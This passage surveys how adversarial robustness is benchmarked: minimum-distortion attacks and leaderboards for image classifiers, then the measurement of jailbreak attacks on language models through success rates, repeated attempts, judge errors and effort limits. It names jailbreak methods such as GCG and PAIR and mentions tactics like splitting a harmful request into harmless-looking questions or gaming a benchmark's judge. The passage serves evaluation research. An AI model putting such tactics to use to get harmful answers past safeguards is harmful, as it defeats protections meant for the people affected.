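Some of the gap between exercises and real code may arise because the two sets contain different defences, but tidy code probably accounts for much of it. If so, in a ranking based on an agent's attacks, a defence with badly documented code would keep a higher accuracy than an equally weak defence with clear code. RobustBench partly avoids this problem by requiring a trained network that the maintainers can run. An agent-based leaderboard would need the same rule, and would have to test every defence with the same agent and the same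 computing time. Each time a better agent became available, the maintainers would have to retest every entry, because the older figures would come from a weaker attack.

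## Benchmarks built on minimum-distortion attacks

Each run of AutoAttack gives one point on a model's robustness curve. A minimum-distortion attack instead returns a distance for every image, and the whole curve can be drawn from those distances. Older attacks of this kind were often slow, sensitive to their settings or tied to one norm. Researchers have since developed faster ones and built benchmarks on them, first to compare attacks and then to rank defences.

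### The fast minimum-norm attack

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, kept the simple steps of projected gradient descent but let the budget change during the search. ("Minimum-norm attack" is the field's usual name for a minimum-distortion attack.) Their method works under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It follows the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest of the others,

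$$L(x')=Z_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y}Z_j(x'),$$

which is positive while the model's label is right and negative once it is wrong. The attack usually starts from the unaltered image and repeats two steps.

First, it sets the radius ε, the largest distortion it currently allows itself:

- If it has not yet fooled the model, it estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing L by the size of the gradient, and adds this to the current distortion.
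- If the current image fools the model, it saves the image if it is the closest so far, then shrinks the radius by a fraction γ.
- If the current image does not fool the model but an earlier one did, it widens the radius by the fraction γ.

The attack then moves the image a distance α in the direction that lowers L fastest and brings the result back inside the radius and the valid pixel range. To stay within the radius, it scales the perturbation down under ℓ2, clips each change under ℓ∞, and keeps only the largest changes under ℓ0.

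Suppose the correct logit leads by 3 and the gradient has length 2. Under ℓ2, the first radius is 3/2 = 1.5. If the attack finds an adversarial example at that distance and γ is 0.1, the radius shrinks to 1.35. After another success it shrinks to 1.215. If the next image does not fool the model, the radius grows to about 1.34. The search keeps crossing the boundary in this way, and γ has to shrink for it to settle. Over K steps, γ falls from γ₀ to γ_K along half a cosine wave:

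$$\gamma_k=\gamma_K+\tfrac12(\gamma_0-\gamma_K)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right).$$

Pintor and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with γ starting at 0.05 or 0.3 and ending at 0.0001. The step length α shrinks in the same way. *HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up that tunes the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with no limit on the radius, so the first steps can search without that constraint.

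One run gives the whole curve because the attack searches for the smallest distortion that succeeds on each image, without a preset budget. Pintor and colleagues record a distance of zero for images the model already misclassifies and infinity for failed attacks.

The method's clearest advantage is that it depends less on careful tuning. Pintor and colleagues ran each attack in two ways, once with the best settings for each image and once with the same settings for every image. These are the median ℓ1 distortions on an adversarially trained MNIST network:

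| Attack | Best settings for each image | Same settings for all images |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 3.08 | 225.7 |
| Brendel and colleagues | 5.81 | 49.83 |
| Fast minimum-norm | 2.95 | 4.18 |

With one group of settings, FAB's median distortion is equivalent to turning about 226 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Finding the best settings for each image took 10 to 16 runs, and few evaluators would repeat that for every model.

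Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation can also succeed at least as often at a fixed budget as attacks designed for that budget. On an ordinary ImageNet network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, the fast minimum-norm attack fooled the model on 65.8% of images and projected gradient descent on 61.7%, with 1,000 queries each.

The fast minimum-norm attack does not always find the smallest distortion. On an MNIST network with a provable defence, its median ℓ2 distortion was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images hindered its first steps. On the adversarially trained network, their attack had the lowest ℓ2 median, 1.23, compared with 1.34 for the attack by Brendel and colleagues. But in 2019 Brendel and colleagues had reported 1.15 for their own attack, on what appears to be the same network. Comparisons of attacks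 are evidently affected by the same mismatches between papers as comparisons of defences.

### AttackBench

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these mismatches by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. They used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most of them defended.

AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image. Each step of a simple attack uses one forward pass to compute the model's output and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so the attack can run for 1,000 steps. AttackBench counts the passes with a wrapper around the model, without changing the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, which stops the search without crashing the program. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found during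 the search, because some programs return the last one even when an earlier one was closer.

Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to find a minimum distance. AttackBench doubles the perturbation budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one failure and one success, then runs a binary search between those two budgets. All ten runs of the attack share the 2,000 passes.

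For each image, AttackBench then takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. These distances give a pooled robustness curve, the best available estimate of the true one. An attack's optimality on a model compares its own curve with the pooled curve:

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{pool}}}.$$

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the pooled curve reaches zero. A_attack and A_pool are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. An attack that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ has an area of ρε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1. The overall score is the average over models, usually given as a percentage.

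An attack can score 98% even when its distances are all 10% above the best ones. Suppose an attack overshoots every minimal distortion by 10% on models A and B from the earlier example, and the pool finds the exact minimum each time. On model A, the attack scores 98%, because A's hardest input needs a distortion of 3.8, which makes ε₀ so large that the errors on the other inputs barely count. On model B, ρε₀ is 5/6 × 1.1 ≈ 0.917, the pooled area is 0.75 and the attack's area is 0.807, so the same overshoot scores 66%.

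The scores are still useful for comparing attacks on the same models, and the differences are large. These are the highest and lowest CIFAR-10 scores under each norm:

| Norm | Highest-scoring attack | Score | Lowest-scoring attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | PDPGD | 39.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | Basic iterative method (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | 22.6% |
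| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | Brendel and colleagues (Foolbox) | 32% |

σ-zero is a recent attack built for ℓ0, and PDPGD is a minimum-distortion attack that covers all four norms. Auto-PGD did well as a distance-finder even though Croce and Hein had designed it for fixed budgets. No attack scored 100% under any norm, so even the best one missed closer adversarial examples that others found. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so that its size doesn't set the length of the step, and none of the attacks in first place keeps a fixed step size. The fast minimum-norm attack has both features. It scored 90.8% under ℓ2 and 85.3% under ℓ0.

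The lowest scores in the table reflect how the attacks were implemented more than the ideas behind them. The attack by Brendel and colleagues had found the shortest distances in their 2019 comparison. The version in Foolbox, an open-source library, fooled the models on only 42.9% of images under ℓ∞, even with no limit on distortion, so the program or its settings must be at fault. Cinà and colleagues ran every program with its default settings, so a low score may come from a poor default.

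### The same attack in different libraries

Auto-PGD's score can depend heavily on the implementation. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting. The Toolbox starts the search from five random points at each perturbation budget, while the original uses one. The extra starts use up the limit of 2,000 passes before the attack has tried smaller budgets. The gap might shrink with a much higher limit, so the 26% applies to the Toolbox version at this limit.

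On ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio. That probably explains much of the gap, though Cinà and colleagues did not report a test that changed only the loss. They also found coding errors, such as one library's DeepFool crashing when an image's label equals the number of classes.

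A defence paper's result is hard to interpret if the paper names the attack but not the library, version and loss used. Two papers could report very different distances for similar defences, both attacked with "Auto-PGD under ℓ1", because the attacks were run with different software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise auditing an implementation before relying on it.

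### Ensembles with a query limit

Running the full pool of attacks on every new defence would take a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) looked for the combination of attacks that comes closest to the pool's result within a set number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one query.

The pool contains seven minimum-distortion attacks, though not all work under every norm. It includes the fast minimum-norm attack, DDN, σ-zero and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its radius during the search. Attacks can start from random points or aim at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. Any misclassification counts as a success, so the target only guides the search. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries.

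A greedy method chooses the ensemble, starting with no attacks. At each stage, it calculates how much each possible way of giving one run more queries within the query budget would raise the average optimality score, then picks the one with the largest gain per extra query. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for each norm. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and continue later.

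The resulting query allocations are very uneven. Under ℓ1, the fast minimum-norm attack's main run gets only 100 queries, because longer runs add little to what the other attacks find. Under ℓ∞, it gets 1,000 in the largest ensemble, while the two versions of the new Auto-PGD together get 7,500.

Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each test. They used 17 of the models to choose the attacks in the ensembles and kept the other 13 for testing. Average optimality on the 13 was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17, so the choice of attacks carried over to new models.

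They then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The table shows the number of models on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack. The last column shows the average change in measured robust accuracy when the ensemble replaces AutoAttack, so a negative number means the ensemble was stronger on average.

| Norm | By optimality over the whole curve | By accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget | Change in accuracy at that budget |
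|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The strongest result is under ℓ2, where one ImageNet network's accuracy at the usual budget was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most leaderboard entries use, AutoAttack was stronger at its own budget on 8 of the 13 models, though the differences were at most 0.9 points. Scionis and colleagues point out that this comparison favours AutoAttack, since they had chosen their ensembles to do well over the whole curve.

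The whole-curve comparison also has a weakness, because it only approximates AutoAttack's curve. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below one of these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. On 8 of the 13 models under ℓ∞, the two optimality scores differ by less than 0.3 points, so an error in the lines could change which attack scores higher.

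AutoAttack does not cover ℓ0, so there is no ready-made comparison for it. The largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the test models, but these scores are relative to a pool of three attacks.

Query counts are also hard to compare directly. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it used between 192 and 7,006 queries on the 13 models, depending on the norm and on how robust the model was. The largest ensemble always uses more queries than AutoAttack. But under ℓ2, the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's accuracy on all 13 models, and it produces the whole curve rather than the single point AutoAttack gives.

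Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to use fewer queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so if the new defence's 4,000-query curve already lies below the established model's 12,000-query curve everywhere, running the other 8,000 queries can't change their order. This shows which model is more robust under these attacks, but not which is truly more robust, since both curves are upper bounds.

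### How much the budget matters to a ranking

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets to check how much the ranking depends on the budget. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

These shifts are large, but some are weaker evidence than others against ranking models at a single budget. At budgets near zero, the order mostly reflects clean accuracy, which leaderboards already list. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose curves crossed beyond the usual budget, so almost all the other changes of order must happen at smaller budgets. The full curve is therefore useful to someone concerned about ℓ∞ attacks with smaller budgets, but there is little evidence that larger budgets would reorder the leaderboard.

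### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank defences without choosing a budget. They imagine an ideal model that, for each image, is as robust as the best real model in the pool for that image. A model's index is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve, with both areas measured up to the budget at which the ideal curve reaches zero.

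The index reduces to something much older. That upper limit is the largest distance found for any model on any image, so it cuts off no model's curve. The area under a complete robustness curve is the mean minimal distortion. If d(x, f) is the distance the ensemble finds for image x and model f, then

$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_x\, d(x,f)}{\operatorname{mean}_x\,\max_{g}\, d(x,g)},$$

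where g runs over all the models in the pool. The denominator is the same for every model, so it cannot affect their order. The index ranks models by their mean distortion, the statistic that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013, now measured with far stronger attacks.

The index therefore has the same weakness as the plain mean. For models A and B, the larger of the two distances on each of the six inputs is 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.8, with a mean of 1.2. Model A's index is 1.0/1.2 ≈ 0.83 and model B's is 0.75/1.2 = 0.625. Input 6 alone puts A ahead, although B is at least as robust at every budget below 1.1. If A needed a distortion of 1.1 on that input instead of 3.8, its index would be 0.73 and B's would be 1.

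Something similar happened under ℓ2 with two real CIFAR-10 networks, one that Wang and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and one that Maini and colleagues had trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together.

| Network | AutoAttack accuracy at 0.5 | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 71.1% | 0.595 |
| Maini and colleagues | 58.9% | 0.604 |

The network by Wang and colleagues leads by 12 points at the standard budget but ranks lower on the index. The two networks' curves cross beyond 0.5, and the other network gains slightly more area at larger budgets than it loses at smaller ones. With 1,000 images, the index gap of 0.009 may be due to chance, but the 12-point lead is not. The network by Wang and colleagues is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects perturbations of about 0.5.

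Like any mean distance, the index gives every budget the same weight, including budgets at which a person could no longer recognise the image. This is hard to defend for most uses. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where on the curve a model is robust, and they tell users to consider which perturbation sizes matter to them. A user who does this will look at the curve and have little need for the index.

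The index also depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a third model joins A and B, needs a distortion of 2.5 on input 2, and is no better than they are on the other inputs. The denominator rises from 1.2 to 1.5, so A's index drops to 0.67 and B's to 0.5, while their order and ratio stay the same. An index of 0.67 from one pool is therefore not comparable with an index of 0.7 from another, which is why Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed reference pool. Adding a constant classifier, which has infinite mean distortion, would make the denominator infinite and the index unusable.

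A stronger attack can raise a model's index. Under ℓ0, the network by Maini and colleagues scored 0.608 with 4,000 queries and 0.646 with 12,000. The extra queries cannot have lengthened the network's distances, so they must have shortened the distances in the denominator by a larger proportion than the network's own. The rankings were steadier than the scores, and most kept the same order at all three query limits.

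The index does not remove the need to choose a norm either. A network by Gowal and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ but 16th under ℓ2. One by Jiang and colleagues, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, ranks first under ℓ1, third under ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th under ℓ∞. The new benchmark is valuable here because RobustBench has no ℓ0 or ℓ1 leaderboard that could have shown this.

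### What the attack pools leave out

Every attack in both benchmarks uses gradients, so all of them could miss the same adversarial examples. One of AttackBench's five CIFAR-10 networks is the defence by Xiao and colleagues. In Croce and Hein's tests, the gradient-free Square Attack worked best against this defence. Because AttackBench's pool has no gradient-free attack, an attack could score 100% on that network and still be far from the nearest adversarial example. Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles do not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square Attack as a safeguard.

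The ensembles also do not adapt to a particular defence. They were fitted to 17 models, most of them adversarially trained, and tested on 13 similar ones. Their success in those tests is good evidence that they will work on other models of this kind, but weak evidence that they will work on a new type of defence.

Pooling makes it easy to add better attacks, because it needs only a distance for each image, whatever attack produced it. AttackBench stores these distances in a readable file with a code that identifies each image, so an evaluator can add new results without repeating the earlier runs. These could come from black-box attacks or from an attack written for one defence. Pintor and colleagues argue that their attack should be as easy to adapt as projected gradient descent, on which it is based.

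An attack written for one defence usually reduces the measured distortion for that defence only. If researchers attack some defences this way and not others, the ranking will favour the defences that nobody has examined closely. A fair comparison would need a similar effort against every defence, and a query limit cannot guarantee this.

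## Comparing defences of language models, where no distortion is defined

A language model generates text in response to another text, called a prompt. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Researchers can't determine which models and defences resist jailbreaks best by measuring how much an attacker has to change each prompt.

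In image tests, a small distortion budget is meant to ensure that the original label still applies to the altered image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that jailbreaks need no such limit. A developer wants the model never to explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so an attacker who gets the instructions has succeeded whether they changed one word of the original prompt or rewrote all of it.

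We could still count the changed characters, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" into a sentence adds four characters, including the space, and reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve the meaning.

Deciding whether an attack on a language model succeeded also takes judgement, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey area between an outright refusal and a harmful answer, which includes answers that cooperate but are incorrect. People also disagree about what is harmful.

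Evaluators also lose a way to check that an attack works. An attack on an image classifier with no limit on distortion must succeed every time, so any failure means the attack is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues reported in early 2025 that automated attacks on language models typically stayed well below 100% success even against undefended models, although nothing limited the prompt. A low success rate could therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak.

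### The attack success rate

Papers usually report the attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version of it as

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } t\leq K \text{ has } J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big].$$

Here q_i is one of n harmful requests, y_it is the model's answer on attempt t, and K is the number of attempts allowed. The judge J, a person or program, returns 1 if the answer counts as a success for the attacker. The result is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, which can be far higher than the share of attempts that succeeded.

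A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The counterpart of clean accuracy is therefore the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues say in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that papers on defences rarely report the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests fully.

### When two success rates are comparable

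In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ask when a difference between two success rates supports a conclusion about which model is safer or which attack is better. Their argument has four steps.

1. A success rate is an estimate. Anyone who calls a model safer because its rate was 40% and another's was 65% is making a claim about more than the requests in the test.
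2. What the rate estimates depends on the threat model and the counting rule. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker has to work with. The counting rule specifies how the results of several attempts combine into one result per request.
3. The two quantities being estimated must be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence.
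4. Each rate must measure its own quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity.

The comparison is meaningful if the last two conditions hold. Their analogy for an unfair comparison is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. More patients would make both figures more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fair.

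The argument seems sound, but it is less certain how often published work breaks these conditions, because Chouldechova and colleagues examine a few well-known papers and don't count failures across the field.

### The effect of repeated attempts

Their main example of incoherence is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one, GCG, on the same model. The new attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while GCG had one.

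If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose that every request to model M has a 1% chance of success per attempt. Model N gives a harmful answer to a tenth of the requests 20% of the time and never to the rest. These are their success rates:

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
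| Model M | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| Model N | 2% | 8.9% | 10% | 10% |

M's rate rises from 1% to 98% although no single attempt has become more effective. The ranking also changes with the number of attempts. N's rate is twice M's after one attempt, but M's is more than six times N's after 100. The two curves cross as robustness curves do, but they are plotted against attempts instead of distortion.

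Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in two Llama 2 models. Under some settings, the success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks work better than repeating the same request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attacks, allowing about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of one unaltered attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, at a setting that makes answers vary widely, it succeeded 83% of the time on one Llama 2 model. The best attack had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 5-point gap is little evidence that the best attack works better than repetition, but an attack should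 not be considered sophisticated if it can't beat repetition.

The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) favours measuring the attack success rate over many attempts, because attackers can automate them. It also finds that the less successful of two attacks can become the more successful one as attempts increase, and proposes a way to predict the success rate over many attempts from the results of a few.

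*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. With a 90% chance of success per attempt, the best-of-10 rate is practically 100%, but the all-of-10 rate is 35%. The best-of-k rule suits an attacker who can retry freely and recognise a good answer, while the all-of-k rule measures how reliable the attack is.

### Errors by the judge

Even when two papers use the same counting rule, judges can distort the result. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate for one attempt per request is

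$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

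Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false alarms on the measured success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the measured attack success rate after 100 attempts will be 63%, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks, using 50 requests to each of three small models. The first judge, keyword matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model, Qwen3, which scores refusals as zero and other answers by how specific and convincing they are. Nguyen and colleagues also put each unaltered request to one of the models, Llama 2, 100 times.

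| Test | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ranked first by keywords | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| No attack, 100 attempts | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The attack in the first row ranks best of the eight when scored by keywords or by the classifier, and worst when scored by Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers that a scoring program had selected from one model, and found that 31 merely restated the request. The classifier records no successes for DeepInception, so it isn't simply more lenient than Qwen3.

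There are no independent labels to show which judge is right. One researcher who informally read the results for the requests without an attack put the success rate at about 42%, which is closest to Qwen3's 50%. With one attempt per request, all three judges had given the same model a rate of 0%. The study is small and Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance, but sampling error can't explain a gap between 96.0% and 2.7%.

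*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four widely used judges against human labels for more than 6,400 answers. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They may be more accurate across all answers, because the human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so a judge with a stricter definition would disagree with them. Errors among flagged answers still directly affect the success rate, because every counted success is a flagged answer.

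The same paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the first judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest uncorrected rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack relies on very many attempts, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag a harmless answer. The correction is rough because it leaves out successes that the judge missed.

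If a judge were too strict by the same amount everywhere, rankings would not change. But Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million answers and found that the gap between them varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models.

### Small test sets and software settings

Commonly used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often test on part of a set, sometimes as few as 40. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two papers could therefore report attack success rates of 45% and 55% for equally robust models.

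Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading the counts off a chart. On 313 harmful requests, an automated judge gave o1 274 correct responses and Claude 247, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). When people judged the answers, o1 scored 92% and Claude 90%, a difference well within chance (p ≈ 0.38). On 250 harmless requests, o1 led by 232 to 222, which was also inconclusive (p ≈ 0.12). The public data alone would not have supported the original conclusion that o1 was better on both kinds of request, but they accept it because o1's developers also tested the models on larger internal data sets.

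Details that papers often omit also change the rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 requests and varied the setup. A chat template is the fixed formatting that separates the user's text from the model's, a system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and quantisation stores the model's parameters with less precision to save memory.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
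|---|---|
| Reference setup, with Meta's recommended template | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Parameters quantised to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, so the effects of quantisation and the template could be chance. The 30-point drop without a system prompt is too large to be chance. In a separate test on Llama 2, a program that mishandled one invisible space at the start of the model's answers cut the same attack's success from 91% to 63%, so a defence tested only with that program would have appeared much stronger than it was.

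### The warning from image defences

Schwinn and colleagues argue that research on language models risks repeating the history of image defences. In their account, image researchers chased better benchmark figures without testing their defences rigorously, and adaptive attacks later broke more than 50 published ones. They describe the conditions for language-model research as worse in almost every respect. Image researchers had a clear definition of failure, generally reliable attacks and open models, while language-model researchers have disputed definitions, weak automated attacks and many proprietary models.

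They also expect fewer outsiders to retest published defences, because attacking a language model takes far more computing and human effort. Agents that write their own attacks might reduce the human effort, but the attacks would still take a lot of computing.

Rando and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Robustness to small ℓp perturbations is precisely defined, yet a decade of work has left it largely unsolved, and they warn that another decade on vaguer problems may produce little progress. Companies often update their models without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. Benchmark scores can also mislead, because a defence could run the benchmark's own judge on every answer and block whatever it flags. This would guarantee a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

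Both papers recommend narrower problems with measurable outcomes. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can be made to use slurs, which a program can detect much more easily than harm in general. They also propose training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret input. A successful input is then known to exist, so an attack that fails must have missed it. This would provide the same check on attacks that unlimited distortion provides for images.

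The main objection is that narrow problems may have little to do with real attacks. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that attackers face whole systems, with filters and monitoring around the model. They add that people, rather than automated attacks, found some simple rewordings that defeated leading models. A benchmark limited to small changes in wording could have missed these, just as ℓp tests missed changes of colour and weather in images.

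Rando and colleagues report a related reply, that the problems look harder because researchers have stopped studying toy versions. Researchers could have limited attackers to adding a fixed number of words, but they mostly chose to study unrestricted attackers. Some researchers also think jailbreaks could be easier to prevent than image attacks, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Schwinn and colleagues add that text may allow defences that images did not, because filters applied to the prompt and the answer have shown strong results.

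Beyer and colleagues give the case for tolerating some noise. Small test sets make research cheaper and can still reveal large effects, and image generation advanced quickly despite criticism of its metrics.

These replies justify testing realistic attacks without a norm. One verified harmful answer proves that a weakness exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such demonstrations from their criticism. But the replies don't justify ranking defences unless the requests, judges and limits on the attacker match.

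### Limiting effort instead of distortion

Without a norm, evaluators can limit the attacker's effort. Beyer and colleagues list several measures that papers have used:

- the average number of queries per success;
- time on a graphics processor, or elapsed time on the same hardware;
- the price of using a commercial model;
- the number of arithmetic operations.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison, as the choice of norm can for images. With its default settings, GCG takes one final answer per request from the model under attack, while another attack, PAIR, takes up to 60. But Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through a model, more than four times the roughly 60,000 that PAIR needs, not counting the judge. A provider that blocks users after a few suspicious prompts would care about the number of answers, and an attacker with little hardware would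 care about the number of forward passes.

If the average number of queries per success covers only the requests where the attack succeeded, it leaves out the most resistant ones. A mean distortion that excludes failed attacks has the same flaw.

Shared benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardise parts of the test, including the requests and the judging. Schwinn and colleagues say that such efforts cover only some of the relevant factors, and Beyer and colleagues find that many new attacks still come with their own code. HarmBench includes copyright violations, which some developers never trained their models to avoid. A model can therefore score worse overall because of its developer's policy rather than any weakness under attack.

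Nguyen and colleagues list how many answers each attack may use per request, and the limits in their main test range from 1 to 25. On the model Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32% with a single answer, while a rival attack scored 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and the rival 16%. The rival attack also had only one starting point instead of five in this second comparison, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal.

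They recommend plotting success against the number of attempts and testing unaltered requests with the same budget. Such a plot resembles a robustness curve, but the number of attempts needed to break a language model depends on the attack as well as the model. An image's minimal distortion depends only on the model and the norm, even if no attack can find it. Against the same language model, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt needs 100 attempts on average, while one with a 10% chance needs 10.
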